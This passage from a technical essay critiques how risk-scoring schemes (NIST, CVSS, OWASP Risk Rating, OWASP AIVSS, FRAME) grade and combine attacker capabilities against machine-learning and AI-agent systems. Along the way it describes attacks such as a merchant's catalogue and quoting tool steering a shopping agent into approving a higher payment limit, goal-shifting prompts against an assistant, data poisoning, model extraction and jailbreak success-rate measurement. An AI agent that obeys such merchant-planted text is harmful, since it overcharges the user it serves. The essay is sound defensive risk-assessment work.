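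### Uneven bands

NIST gives each grade of attacker capability both a band on a scale from 0 to 100 and a single value out of 10:

| Grade | Attacker, in brief | Band | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very High | Very sophisticated and well resourced; can keep up coordinated attacks | 96–100 | 10 |
| High | Sophisticated, with significant resources; can coordinate several attacks | 80–95 | 8 |
| Moderate | Moderate resources, expertise and opportunities; several attacks | 21–79 | 5 |
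| Low | Limited resources, expertise and opportunities | 5–20 | 2 |
| Very Low | Very limited resources, expertise and opportunities | 0–4 | 0 |

The descriptions mostly restate the grades, so the words "limited" and "moderate" give little help to an assessor who can't decide between Low and Moderate. Each description also combines expertise, resources and opportunity, so a brilliant student with no money doesn't match any of them. The Common Criteria avoid this problem by grading each factor separately.

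The bands at both ends of the scale are narrow, and Moderate, in the middle, covers more than half of it. This reserves the extreme grades for extreme cases. It also gives an attacker who scores 79 the same grade as one who scores 21, but a different grade from one who scores 80.

The two sets of numbers give different ratios. Using the midpoints of the bands, 87.5 for High and 12.5 for Low, a High attacker counts seven times as much as a Low one. Using the single values, 8 and 2, a High attacker counts four times as much. A scheme that only ranks attackers gives the same order either way, but one that multiplies or averages the scores has to use one column or the other, and the table gives no reason to prefer either.

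The cut-off points also don't seem to come from facts about attackers. NIST uses the same bands and values for an attacker's capability, the attacker's intent, how closely the attacker targets one organisation and how far the effects of an accident spread. It is very unlikely that all four really have the same spacing. The bands reflect a general view that extremes are rare. NIST allows organisations to annotate the scales if they need to.

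### Fitted constants

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates flaws in software from 0 to 10. FIRST, an association of security response teams, maintains it. Version 3.1, from 2019, has a formula for how easy a flaw is to exploit, although version 4.0 has since dropped it:

> exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

Each of the four factors has a short list of grades, and each grade has a weight:

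| Factor | Weights |
|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network 0.85; adjacent network 0.62; local 0.55; physical 0.20 |
| Attack complexity | Low 0.77; high 0.44 |
| Privileges required | None 0.85; low 0.62; high 0.27 |
| User interaction | None 0.85; required 0.62 |

The weights for low and high privileges are larger if the damage spreads beyond the component that contains the flaw.

Heartbleed, a flaw in a widely used encryption library that became public in 2014, let anyone on the internet read parts of a server's memory. The attacker needed no account, no special conditions and no mistake by a user. Its exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89, the highest possible value. A separate formula gives 3.60 for the impact, because the flaw exposed confidential data but did not let the attacker change anything or stop the server. The two add up to about 7.48, which CVSS rounds up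 to 7.5. If the attacker had needed an administrator's account, the weight of 0.27 would have reduced exploitability to 1.23.

The grades are not equally spaced. Going from no privileges to low ones cuts the score by about a quarter, and going from low to high cuts the remainder by more than half. To set these numbers, a working group at FIRST graded real vulnerabilities on each factor and sorted them by overall severity. With help from the consultancy Deloitte & Touche, it then adjusted the constants until the formula roughly reproduced the group's ratings.

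The spacing is therefore based on expert opinion about whole vulnerabilities, which is easier to give than an opinion about the number for "low privileges". It isn't based on data about how often attackers exploit each kind of flaw. The group also chose the form of the equation before fitting it, and a different form would have led to different weights.

Even a perfect fit would determine only the ratios between the attack-vector weights. Multiplying all four weights by 1.1 and dividing the formula's constant, 8.22, by 1.1 leaves every exploitability score unchanged. The fit can determine that a local attack counts for 65% as much as a network attack (0.55/0.85), but it can't establish that the 0.85 is a probability.

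Bitton and colleagues nevertheless used such weights as probabilities when they estimated the risk of multi-step attacks on a company that uses machine learning. They took three weights for attack complexity from CVSS version 2 (0.71 for low, 0.61 for medium and 0.35 for high) and used them as the chance that an attacker succeeds in exploiting a flaw. They assigned the same three numbers to attacks on the model itself, according to how well each attack performs.

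In their example, the attacker can evade the model directly or break into a web server and a database to poison its training data. Direct evasion has a likelihood of about 0.6 and an impact of 0.33, for a risk of 0.2. The poisoning route has a likelihood of 0.71 × 0.61 × 0.35 = 0.15 and an impact of 0.66, for a risk of 0.1. They conclude that the company should deal with evasion first.

The calculation assigns 0.35 to the poisoning attack because its performance is low, but the printed equation gives 0.71 for low performance and 0.35 for high. The equation is probably a mistake, since an attack that works better should not be less likely to succeed. But using 0.71 would double the risk of the poisoning route to 0.2 and make the two routes nearly equal in risk, so the advice to deal with evasion first depends on a constant that CVSS's designers chose for a different formula.

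### Pairwise comparison by experts

Elsewhere in the same work, Bitton and colleagues obtained numbers by asking experts to compare two capabilities at a time on a nine-level scale. A typical question was whether it is harder for an attacker to get access to surrogate data or to sensor data, and by how much. This method is the analytic hierarchy process, which the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed for decisions with many criteria.

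An invented example with three capabilities shows how it works. Suppose an expert thinks that access to the model is moderately harder to get than access to the training data, and that the training data are moderately harder to get than surrogate data. The expert also thinks that the model is strongly harder to get than surrogate data. On Saaty's scale "moderately" counts as 3 and "strongly" as 5, which gives this comparison matrix:

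| | Model | Training data | Surrogate data |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model** | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| **Training data** | 1/3 | 1 | 3 |
| **Surrogate data** | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1 |

Each entry is the difficulty of the row divided by the difficulty of the column, so the entries below the diagonal are the inverses of those above it. To get the weights, multiply the three numbers in each row, take the cube root, and divide by the total of the three roots. The results are 0.64 for the model, 0.26 for the training data and 0.10 for surrogate data. (For larger matrices, the method uses the principal eigenvector, which gives the same answer when there are three items.)

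The answers don't quite fit together. If the model is three times as hard to get as the training data, and the training data are three times as hard to get as surrogate data, then the model should be nine times as hard, not five. The consistency ratio measures this kind of mismatch:

> consistency ratio = (λ − n) / (n − 1) / R

Here n is the number of items, and λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix, which equals n when the answers agree perfectly. R is the average of (λ − n) / (n − 1) for matrices filled in at random, about 0.58 for three items. In the example, λ is 3.04 and the ratio is 0.03, below the usual limit of 0.1. If the expert had judged the model and surrogate data equally hard to get, the ratio would have been 0.48.

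Eight experts in security and adversarial machine learning filled in the questionnaire. When an expert's ratio went above 0.1, Bitton and colleagues asked for revised answers, so every expert's final ratio was below the limit. They then tested how well the experts agreed, which gave 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, and averaged the weights across all eight.

The experts considered the deployed model file the hardest thing to obtain, and thought surrogate data and sensor data were easy to obtain. Among the defences, trying new versions on a few users before full release had a weight of 0.095, compared with 0.013 for a basic system with no such protection. Leaking information (0.081) and giving wrong answers (0.066) had higher weights than denial of service (0.024).

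From these weights, Bitton and colleagues calculated a severity score for each attack. The score takes account of impact as well as difficulty, and the more an attack requires, the lower it is:

| Attack | Severity |
|---|---|
| Model extraction through queries | 8.0 |
| Evasion using only decisions | 7.9 |
| Black-box membership inference | 7.7 |
| White-box evasion | 6.9 |
| White-box membership inference | 6.8 |
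| White-box poisoning | 5.6 |

White-box poisoning has the lowest score of all the attacks rated in the 2021 scheme, yet it ranks first for phones in the O-RAN scheme, which Bitton also helped to design. The O-RAN scores are for one particular system, but that can't fully explain the difference, because a phone's owner has less access than most attackers. In the 2021 scheme, every demanding requirement counts against an attack, whereas the O-RAN average lets easy requirements make up for hard ones.

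Two of the scores look wrong and may have been swapped. Evasion through a substitute model scores 7.6 if the attacker trains the substitute on the real training data and 7.1 if the attacker uses similar data, although similar data are much easier to get. The accompanying text also lists the version with similar data among the most severe attacks.

Pairwise comparison uses more information than equal spacing, because the experts judge how much harder one thing is than another. But they answer in words, which the method converts to numbers by convention. If "moderately" counted as 2 and "strongly" as 3, the same answers would give weights of 0.54, 0.30 and 0.16 instead of 0.64, 0.26 and 0.10. The model would then be about three times as hard to get as surrogate data, not six times. Both sets of weights pass the consistency check, which detects contradictions between answers but can't detect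 consistent errors.

The method also takes a lot of work. Comparing every pair of the eleven kinds of access in the 2021 scheme would take 55 questions, so Bitton and colleagues grouped them and had experts compare only items within a group. Breier and colleagues left out pairwise comparison because they thought it would require too many inputs from the assessor.

The weights compare different capabilities rather than grades of the same capability, so they can show that a model file is harder to get than surrogate data but not how far Hard is from Medium. A tool designer could ask experts to judge that distance in the same way, once both grades had anchors clear enough to compare.

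### Zero and one

If a scheme multiplies its scores, a single zero makes the whole product zero, however easy the rest of the attack is. That result is right when the attacker cannot possibly get something essential. NIST's Very Low grade also has a value of 0, but multiplying by it would be wrong because the grade describes an attacker who has some resources, though very limited ones.

Umanskiy and colleagues avoid the problem by setting their lowest level, Very Low, to 0.001. Low is 0.25 on their scale, so one Very Low reduces a product about as much as five Lows do (0.25⁵ is just under 0.001). If Very Low were 0.0625, it would count for exactly two Lows, but neither ratio follows from what the grades mean.

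A cleaner solution is to take impossibility off the scale. An assessor can first ask whether the actor could get the capability at all, and grade the difficulty only if so. NIST lets organisations drop an attack from consideration if they have identified no adversary able to carry it out. Assessors should record and date the reason for dropping an attack, as they would for a grade.

If the scores are probabilities, giving "Very Easy" a score of 1 means that the attacker is certain to succeed, which is a strong claim. When a scheme multiplies its scores, a 1 also means that very easy requirements don't lower the result, so an attack with ten of them scores the same as an attack with only one. If Very Easy were worth 0.95 instead, the attack with ten requirements would score about 0.60.

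## Combining capability scores: average, product and minimum

Assessors can combine the scores for the capabilities an attack requires by averaging them, multiplying them or taking the lowest. Each rule is based on a different assumption about how the parts of an attack fit together, and the choice of rule can change which attack ranks first.

The average, product and minimum can be compared on a simple illustrative scale where Very Easy is 1.0, Easy 0.8, Medium 0.6, Hard 0.4 and Very Hard 0.2. Attack R requires one Very Easy and one Very Hard capability, attack S requires one Medium and one Hard capability, and attack T requires ten Easy ones.

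| Attack | Scores | Average | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 1.0, 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.2 |
| S | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.4 |
| T | 0.8, ten times | 0.80 | 0.107 | 0.8 |

Averaging the grades ranks the attacks T, R, S. Multiplying them reverses that order, and taking the minimum gives T, S, R. An operator who could defend against only one attack would choose T under the average or the minimum but S under the product, even though the grades are the same.

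### What an average assumes

An average lets an easy step make up for a very hard one. For example, an attack might require stealing a model from a well-guarded server, which is very hard (0.2), and then sending it an input, which is Very Easy (1.0). Its average is 0.6, the same as the score of an attack with a single Medium requirement. If the attack also required an ordinary internet connection, another Very Easy capability, the average would rise to 0.73, although an extra requirement can't make an attack easier.

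Averages suit repeated measurements of one thing, such as three readings of a patient's blood pressure, but not capabilities that an attacker needs together. If the scores are probabilities, their average is the chance of success for an attacker who needs only one of the capabilities and picks it at random. An attacker who could choose would pick the easiest, so R would score 1.

An attack tree is a diagram that breaks an attacker's goal into steps and marks whether the attacker needs all of them or any one of them. *Efficient Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (2021) gives an example with two routes to the same goal. One route has a single step with a 0.07 probability of success. The other needs two steps, with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.01, so it succeeds with probability 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095, about a seventh of the first route's. Averaging the two steps would instead give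 0.48 and make this route look about seven times as likely to succeed as the first.

### When a product is correct

Multiplication treats the steps as hurdles that the attacker has to clear one after another. The exact rule is:

> P(all steps succeed) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, if step 1 succeeded) × P(step 3, if steps 1 and 2 succeeded) × …

For any attack, multiplying the scores gives the probability that every step succeeds, provided each score is the probability of a step given that the earlier ones succeeded. If the assessor scores each step separately, the product is correct only when the steps are independent, meaning that success at one doesn't change the chance of success at the others. Shapira and colleagues multiply capability scores in FRAME, and the product is a probability only if the scores meet one of these conditions.

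*Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol that lets AI agents pay for things on a user's behalf, describes an attack that fails if any of its three steps is missing. A user asks an agent to buy a camera for no more than $50, and a dishonest merchant wants permission to charge $80. The agent has a component that checks proposed payments against the user's request, but its instructions have been changed so that it accepts differences the context seems to justify. The merchant states in its catalogue that a $50 purchase may need a limit of up to $80, and its quoting tool returns a price range of $50 to $80. The agent raises no warning, and the user approves the higher limit.

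Suppose, using invented numbers, that the check has a 0.4 probability of being weak, and that each of the merchant's two tricks works with probability 0.8 against a weak check and 0.2 against an intact one. The attack then succeeds through this route with probability 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.256. An assessor who graded the tricks against the agent as designed, with an intact check, would get 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.016, a sixteenth of the correct value.

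### When nobody knows how the steps depend on each other

The separate probabilities still limit the answer. Take 100 attempts at an attack with two steps, each of which would succeed in 80 of them. If the same 20 attempts would fail at both steps, 80 succeed overall. If 20 would fail at the first step and a different 20 at the second, only 60 succeed. Two steps at 0.8 therefore succeed together with a probability between 0.6 and 0.8, and independence gives 0.64. For n steps:

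> lowest possible = sum of the probabilities − (n − 1), or 0 if that is negative
>
> highest possible = the smallest of the probabilities

A skill that helps with both steps raises the joint probability towards the top of the range. The joint probability can fall towards the bottom if success at one step makes the next one harder, for example when stealing the training data sets off an alarm and the operator replaces the model.

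For R the range is a single value, 0.2, because one of the steps is certain. S could be anywhere from 0 to 0.4, and T anywhere from 0 to 0.8. Even if every score in the table were an accurate probability, nobody could rank the three attacks without knowing how their steps depend on each other.

The same limits show that an average can't be the probability of getting everything an attack requires unless all the scores are equal. That probability can't exceed the lowest score, and an average of unequal scores always does. R's average is three times the highest possible probability.

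### One login, several capabilities

Insiders are the clearest case of dependence. Suppose an employee of a mobile operator has a login that gives access to the training data, the labels and the model file. An outsider can get all three by stealing the login, which the assessor considers Hard (0.4). An assessor who scores each capability separately will reasonably answer Hard three times, and the product is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064. The right calculation is 0.4 × 1 × 1 = 0.4, because the login that gives the attacker one capability also gives the other two. If the threat actor is the employee, all three scores are 1.

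The average and the minimum both give the outsider the correct score of 0.4, but only by coincidence. They would also give 0.4 if the data, the labels and the model were behind three unrelated logins, which would make the attack harder.

A scheme can reduce the problem by recording where each capability comes from. *Beyond the Mandate* separates the capabilities an actor has in normal operation from those it would have to gain by breaking into something. A company that runs part of the payment system already controls its machines, can read their memory and can influence software releases. An outsider starts with almost none of these capabilities, but by compromising a single component gains all of its permissions at once. In one of the designs, the buyer's and seller's agents share a tool server, so whoever controls that server can interfere with both sides of a purchase. An assessor could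 give the server takeover a single grade for difficulty, then score every capability that comes with it as 1.

### The number of steps

The scores of ten Easy steps multiply to 0.107, about half the score of one Very Hard step. This product is right if the attack really has ten independent steps and each stops one attacker in five. But the number of steps also depends on how finely someone has described the attack.

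Suppose a scheme asks how easily an attacker can get false records into the training data, and the answer is Easy, or 0.8. A more careful designer asks separately how easily the attacker can send false signals and how easily they can get the network to store them. If both answers are Easy, the product is 0.64, so the more detailed questionnaire makes the same attack look less likely.

If a step scored 0.8 is split into two equal parts, each part needs a score of 0.894 to keep the product at 0.8. With ten equal parts, each needs 0.978. The scale has nothing between 0.8 and 1.0, so the assessor must either exaggerate the difficulty of the parts or treat them as certain. Multiplying scores therefore favours attacks that the designer has described in fewer steps. Assessors can avoid this only by giving smaller steps proportionately higher scores, which a fixed list of grades doesn't allow.

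Taking the nth root of the product of n scores (the geometric mean) removes the effect of the number of scores. T goes back to 0.8, while R scores 0.45 and S 0.49. The drawback is that ten real hurdles now score the same as one of equal difficulty.

An ordinary average has a similar problem, because splitting a step gives that part of the attack more weight. If the designer split the Very Easy part of R into three Very Easy steps, R's average would rise from 0.6 to 0.8.

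In the O-RAN scores for malicious phones, a single entry can change which of two attacks ranks higher. That scheme's average ranks white-box poisoning above white-box evasion. The product gives the same order, at 0.082 for poisoning's ten scores and 0.077 for evasion's seven. But the published likelihood for poisoning fits only if one of its ten scores is 0.5 instead of 0.8, and that change lowers its product to 0.051, below evasion's. The minimum can't separate the two attacks because the lowest score for each is 0.4.

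### When the hardest step decides

Taking the minimum assumes that anyone who can manage the hardest step can manage the rest. This is a good assumption about skill, since someone who can extract a model from a locked chip can also run a downloaded script. *ATM* (2023), which presents a formal language for questions about attack trees, defines the skill level an attack requires as the highest level that any of its steps requires. On a scale where higher scores mean easier steps, this is the lowest score.

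Other kinds of difficulty combine differently. *A Unified Compositional View of Attack Tree Metrics* (2025) adds the costs of required steps and assumes that an attacker with alternatives takes the cheapest. *Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes (with Appendix)* (2025) also adds the times of steps that must be done in sequence.

| What the number measures | If the attacker needs every step | If the attacker needs any one |
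|---|---|---|
| Skill | Take the highest | Take the lowest |
| Money | Add | Take the lowest |
| Time, for steps in sequence | Add | Take the lowest |
| Probability of success | Multiply | Take the highest |

A grade such as Hard can mean that a step is expensive, slow, technically difficult or unlikely to work. If one questionnaire mixes these meanings, no single rule for combining scores suits all its answers. For example, an attacker with €10,000 can afford any one step of an attack that has ten steps costing €5,000 each, but can't afford the whole attack. The average and the minimum would both give the whole attack the same score as a single step.

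The minimum is practical because it needs only the order of the grades, but it ignores everything except the hardest step. An attack with ten Very Hard requirements gets the same score as an attack with one, and a defence that makes an Easy step Medium does not change the score if another step is already Hard. Five grades allow only five possible results, so a list of 16 attacks will contain many ties.

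### OWASP Risk Rating

OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, publishes a general Risk Rating Methodology that averages eight factors to estimate likelihood. The assessor scores each factor from 0 to 9. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a survey that applied the method to 52 threats to language-model systems, gave these scores to an attack that copies a model by querying it:

| Factor | Low end of the scale | High end of the scale | Copying a model |
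|---|---|---|---|
| Skill of the attackers | No technical skills (1) | Security penetration skills (9) | 6 |
| Motive | Low or no reward (1) | High reward (9) | 4 |
| Opportunity | Needs full access or expensive resources (0) | Needs no access or resources (9) | 0 |
| Size of the group | Developers or administrators (2) | Anonymous internet users (9) | 6 |
| Ease of discovery | Practically impossible (1) | Automated tools available (9) | 9 |
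| Ease of exploit | Theoretical (1) | Automated tools available (9) | 1 |
| Awareness | Unknown (1) | Public knowledge (9) | 9 |
| Intrusion detection | Active detection (1) | Not logged (9) | 8 |

The average is 5.4, near the top of the Medium band, which runs from 3 to just under 6. But the attack has the lowest possible score for opportunity, because it requires full access or expensive resources, and for ease of exploit, because the exploit is only theoretical. High scores for publicity and weak detection offset these low scores in the average.

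Some of this averaging is defensible. Motive and group size are both evidence about how often people will try an attack, and an assessor can reasonably weigh one against the other. Opportunity and ease of exploit work more like requirements, so a defender's poor logs don't help an attacker who can't afford the resources for the attack.

OWASP introduces its method with the formula "Risk = Likelihood * Impact" but doesn't multiply the average likelihood and impact scores. The assessor instead sorts each average into Low, Medium or High and looks up the severity in a three-by-three grid. In OWASP's own example, the likelihood is 4.375 (Medium) and the technical impact is 7.25 (High), so the technical severity is High. But the business impact is only 2.25 (Low), and OWASP prefers business impact where the assessor has good information about it, so the final severity is Low. Half of the example's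 eight likelihood scores don't match any listed option. Motive gets a 2, for instance, although the options are 1, 4 and 9.

*LLM in the Middle* reports the product of the averages next to the label from the grid, and the two sometimes rank attacks differently. An attack that stops a language model from using some of its capabilities scores 5.75 for both likelihood and impact, which gives a product of 33.1 and a label of Medium. Theft of users' data scores 6.5 for likelihood and 3.75 for impact. Its product is lower, at 24.4, but its label is High because its likelihood meets the cut-off of 6. If the survey had graded the first attack's exploit as easy (5) instead of difficult (3), that attack's likelihood would have risen to 6 and its label to High.

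OWASP also multiplied a likelihood rating by the average technical impact for its 2017 list of the ten most serious risks to web applications, according to its *Top 10 2017 Note About Risks*. The likelihood rating did not include how likely anyone was to attack.

### OWASP AIVSS

OWASP's newer Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) is for AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks using outside tools. Version 0.8 came out on 19 March 2026, according to *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Ken Huang, 2026). It starts from a flaw's CVSS 4.0 base score and adds an uplift for features of the agent that could make the damage worse:

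> uplift = (10 − CVSS base score) × (factor sum / 10) × threat multiplier
>
> AIVSS = (CVSS base score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The factor sum adds the scores of ten features, each scored 0 if absent, 0.5 if limited and 1 if fully present. The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.50 if no exploit is known. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or no defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

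In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker uses a long series of prompts to shift the goal of an online assistant, which then gives inaccurate answers. The attack is complicated and does little direct harm, so the base score is only 2.1. The ten factors are:

| Factor | Score |
|---|---|
| Acts without human approval | 0.5 |
| Has powerful tools | 0 |
| Takes instructions in natural language | 1 |
| Uses information about its surroundings | 1 |
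| Behaves unpredictably | 1 |
| Makes decisions that are hard to trace | 1 |
| Keeps a memory between sessions | 1 |
| Can change its identity or permissions | 0 |
| Works with other agents | 0 |
| Can modify itself | 1 |

The scores add up to 6.5. With a threat multiplier of 0.97, the uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98. With no mitigation, the total is 7.08, which rounds to 7.1 and falls in the High band. Strong mitigation would reduce it to 4.7. Mitigation cannot reduce a score of 10 below 6.7, though OWASP describes this floor as provisional.

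The factor sum divided by ten is an average, so having no powerful tools counts for no more than any other missing feature. The way the formula joins that average to the base score is different from all three rules above. Before mitigation, it is equivalent to:

> 10 − AIVSS = (10 − CVSS base score) × (1 − factor sum / 10 × threat multiplier)

With everything rescaled to run from 0 to 1, this is the formula for the probability that at least one of two independent events happens. Either a serious flaw or a powerful agent can therefore bring the score close to 10 on its own. Even a flaw with a base score of 0, which means it does no damage, would score 9.7 in an agent with all ten features.

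What an attacker needs affects only the base score, because the ten factors describe the agent. The uplift then removes much of the difference between a demanding attack and an easy one. In another example from OWASP, a disgruntled employee with high privileges corrupts the database that a public-relations agent relies on. The base score is 5.8 and the final score is 8.9. If the attack had needed no inside access and the base score had been three points higher, the final score would have risen by only 0.8. All ten of OWASP's examples are rated High or Critical, although their base scores range from 2.1 to 9.4.

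In an earlier version of AIVSS, OWASP averaged the base score and the factor sum, on the principle that the flaw and the agent matter equally, and then multiplied the result by the threat multiplier. The agent's features could therefore lower the score of a serious flaw. *Beyond the Mandate* still used that formula in August 2026. One of its threats, the reuse of a customer's signed payment authorisation, has a base score of 8.9 and a factor sum of 4.0 when a single agent handles the purchase. The formula lowers the score to 6.3, or Medium.

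The same inputs would give 9.3, or Critical, under the formula in version 0.8, although that version also replaced one of the ten factors. The difference mattered because the analysis demonstrated attacks only for the eight threats, out of 48, that reached the High band, and reusing a payment authorisation wasn't one of them.

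## FRAME: multiplying capability scores with published attack success rates

Shapira and colleagues released FRAME in August 2025. Where the O-RAN method averages capability scores, FRAME multiplies them. It also replaces a graded judgement of each attack's effectiveness with success rates from published experiments. In outline:

> risk = feasibility × success rate × impact × 10

Each term takes several steps to work out, and the feasibility term goes through a rescaling that undoes much of the effect of multiplying.

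### The questionnaire

The assessor chooses a threat actor and answers 33 questions. Four describe the system (its architecture, task, data type and domain), and 11 ask how much harm various outcomes would do. The other 18 cover what Shapira and colleagues call feasibility factors:

| Subject | Factors |
|---|---|
| Training data | Manipulating the data; manipulating the labels; validation by the operator |
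| Model and training | Manual feature engineering; manipulating the model's parameters; how often the operator retrains; retraining from scratch or fine-tuning; feedback during training; system metrics during training; online evaluation |
| Model in use | Manipulating inputs digitally; manipulating inputs physically; validation of inputs; feedback to users; system metrics |
| Knowledge | The training data; similar data; the model |

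The team drew up a fixed mapping from the literature and refined it with specialists. It shows which factors matter for each of nearly 80 attacks. Evasion using only the model's decisions depends on feature engineering, input validation, feedback to users and a way to submit inputs. Some kinds of poisoning depend on about ten factors.

ChatGPT rewrites the questions to fit a description of the system before the assessor sees them. For a model that scores product reviews, the question about compromising the training data becomes one about getting manipulated reviews into the training set. The new question is easier to answer and names the asset. But rewriting can steer the assessor. The rewritten question about physical manipulation includes a note that this rarely applies to online platforms and that the assessor may consider answering "Not Possible". The advice is sensible here, but it comes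 from the language model, not the system's owner. Shapira and colleagues do not report comparing answers to the original and rewritten questions.

FRAME doesn't give the numerical value of any grade. It states only that answers are scaled between 0 and 1, and the full questionnaire lists the grades without values. It also withholds the answers for its six test systems to protect the companies involved. Readers can't recompute FRAME's scores by hand, though they can recompute most of the O-RAN scores.

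### From a product to a normalised score

FRAME calculates two products for an attack, because an attacker may manipulate inputs digitally, for example through an online interface, or physically, for example by putting a sticker on a road sign. One product includes the score for digital manipulation, and the other includes the score for physical manipulation. Both include the scores of all the other factors the attack depends on.

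Some factors lower an attack's score because the attacker lacks something the attack doesn't need. For example, FRAME grades feedback from full access, through confidence scores and decisions, to no feedback. Decisions presumably score lower than full access, even for attacks designed to work with decisions alone. Published success rates for such attacks already reflect the limited feedback, so FRAME counts the limitation twice.

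The next step takes the logarithm of each product and rescales the results:

> normalised feasibility = (log(product + ε) − min) / (max − min)

Here min and max are the lowest and highest values of log(product + ε) among all attacks in the same mode, digital or physical. The easiest attack in each mode therefore always gets 1 and the hardest 0. Epsilon (ε) is a small constant added because a product can be 0, which has no logarithm. Shapira and colleagues don't give its value. They use the logarithm to keep extremely high values from having too much influence.

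A logarithm turns multiplication back into addition, so each factor shifts the result by a fixed amount. Suppose Very Hard is worth 0.2, the easiest attack has a product of 0.64, ε is 0.000001 and the list includes an attack with a product of 0. One Very Hard requirement then cuts an attack's product by 80% but lowers its normalised feasibility by only 0.12. Multiplying is attractive mainly because a single near-impossible requirement pulls down the whole score, and the logarithm removes most of that effect.

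Only the two questions about manipulating inputs offer "Not Possible" as an answer, so if a threat actor has no access to the training data, the strongest answer the assessor can choose is "Very Hard".

### How epsilon and the list of attacks change the result

Suppose three invented attacks are scored on a scale with equal steps of 0.2, where Easy is 0.8 and Hard is 0.4. Attack A needs two Easy capabilities, so its product is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Attack B needs one Easy and one Hard capability, so its product is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. Attack C needs something that is not possible, so its product is 0.

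| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0 |
| Normalised, ε = 0.01 | 1 | 0.84 | 0 |
| Normalised, ε = 0.000001 | 1 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Normalised without C, either ε | 1 | 0 | – |

B is half as feasible as A before the rescaling. Afterwards it is 84% or 95% as feasible, depending on the choice of ε, which has nothing to do with either attack. With C on the list, log(ε) is the bottom of the scale, so a smaller ε lowers the bottom and brings the scores of A and B closer together at the top. As ε approaches 0, the feasibility of every attack with a product above 0 approaches 1, and the answers about capabilities stop affecting the ranking.

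The choice of ε can change which attack ranks first. Suppose attacks A and B would do equal harm and have published success rates of 0.50 and 0.55. A's likelihood is 0.50 whether ε is 0.01 or 0.000001, but B's rises from 0.46 to 0.52 with the smaller value. The order flips when ε is about 0.0003. Without the rescaling, A would rank first, with a likelihood of 0.32 to B's 0.18.

Removing C has a larger effect, because B becomes the hardest attack on the list and gets a feasibility of 0. Its risk score is then 0 however much harm it would do. Adding a harder but possible attack with a product of 0.08 would raise B's feasibility to about 0.67. If that attack then became easier and its product rose to 0.16, B's feasibility would fall to about 0.5, although B itself had not changed.

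FRAME uses the same list of attacks for every system, so this problem won't arise on every run. It will arise when someone revises the list, or when a changed answer makes the hardest attack easier or harder. The result also depends on whether the program removes impossible attacks before or after it finds the minimum. The formula covers all attacks, which suggests that the impossible ones stay in and set the bottom of the scale for the rest.

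If an operator adds a defence that makes A as hard as B, both attacks have a product of 0.32 and a feasibility of 1, so A's score stays the same while B's rises. Feature engineering is a factor for every attack in the mapping, so the answer to the question about it multiplies every product by the same number and almost cancels out.

Since the easiest attack always scores 1, the result no longer shows how easy that attack is in absolute terms. One system's easiest attack may have a product of 0.64 and another's a product of 0.01, but both score 1 for feasibility. Shapira and colleagues nevertheless compare scores between systems. They also suggest that the owner of a system with several models could run FRAME on each one and merge the results into a single list. That list would rank the easiest attack on a well-protected model the same as the easiest attack on an exposed one if their impacts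 and success rates were equal.

The formula breaks down in one common case. If physical manipulation is impossible and the program applies the physical score to every attack, as the equation states, every physical product is 0, so the maximum equals the minimum and the formula divides 0 by 0. The software must handle this somehow, because most of the test systems are online services, but the paper doesn't explain how.

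### Success rates from published papers

FRAME's clearest improvement on the O-RAN method is its use of published attack success rates instead of graded effectiveness scores. A measured rate, such as 60 successes in 100 trials, is on a ratio scale, so multiplying by it makes sense. An owner who doubts the rate can look up the experiment that produced it.

To collect the rates, Shapira and colleagues searched Google Scholar for papers published since 2010 in selected conferences and journals. They had GPT-4o extract the details of each attack, including the target model, the attacker's knowledge and the success rate. A paper that tested a white-box and a black-box attack in two domains produced four records. The team checked 50 random records by hand and gave them an average accuracy score of 0.8. They don't report how often the success rate was right, although it is the only part of a record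 used as a number in the calculation.

FRAME looks for records that match both the attack and the system. If it finds exact matches, it uses only those. Otherwise it relaxes the criteria step by step, groups the records into batches by how closely they match, and calculates a weighted average:

> success rate = sum of (weight × batch average) / sum of weights

Closer batches get larger weights, regardless of how many papers they contain. For example, if a batch with one close match has a success rate of 0.6 and a weight of 3, and a batch of fifty looser matches has an average success rate of 0.9 and a weight of 1, the combined rate is 0.675. These weights are invented because the paper doesn't give the real ones.

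The estimates probably depend heavily on the loose matches. Computer vision accounts for 56% of the publications, and attacks on availability make up 4% of the records. For systems that process text, 94% of the records concern integrity and most of the rest concern privacy. An estimate of how often an attacker could slow down a model that reads product reviews must therefore rely largely on experiments with other kinds of data.

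Even close matches may not be comparable. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine success rates for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a language model to comply with harmful requests. In one study they discuss, a new method had a success rate of 0.89 and an established one had 0.31. But the researchers used the best of 392 responses to each request for the new method and a single response for the established one. If each response has a 1% chance of success, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 will succeed.

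Measured attack success rates also depend on the errors of whoever judges success. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, the measured rates are 0.60 and 0.46.

Their examples all come from language models, but the problem of counting attempts applies to any attack that works by trial and error. Shapira and colleagues don't include the number of attempts in the details they list for their records. Success can also mean different things for different attacks. In a balanced test of membership inference, an accuracy of 0.5 is no better than random guessing, whereas an evasion attack with a success rate of 0.5 deceives the model half the time.

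Attacks through a substitute model appear in the top five for all six test systems. According to *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (2025), most published results for these attacks come from substitutes whose training data overlap with the target's. A real outsider may not have such data, so these results make the attacks look too effective.

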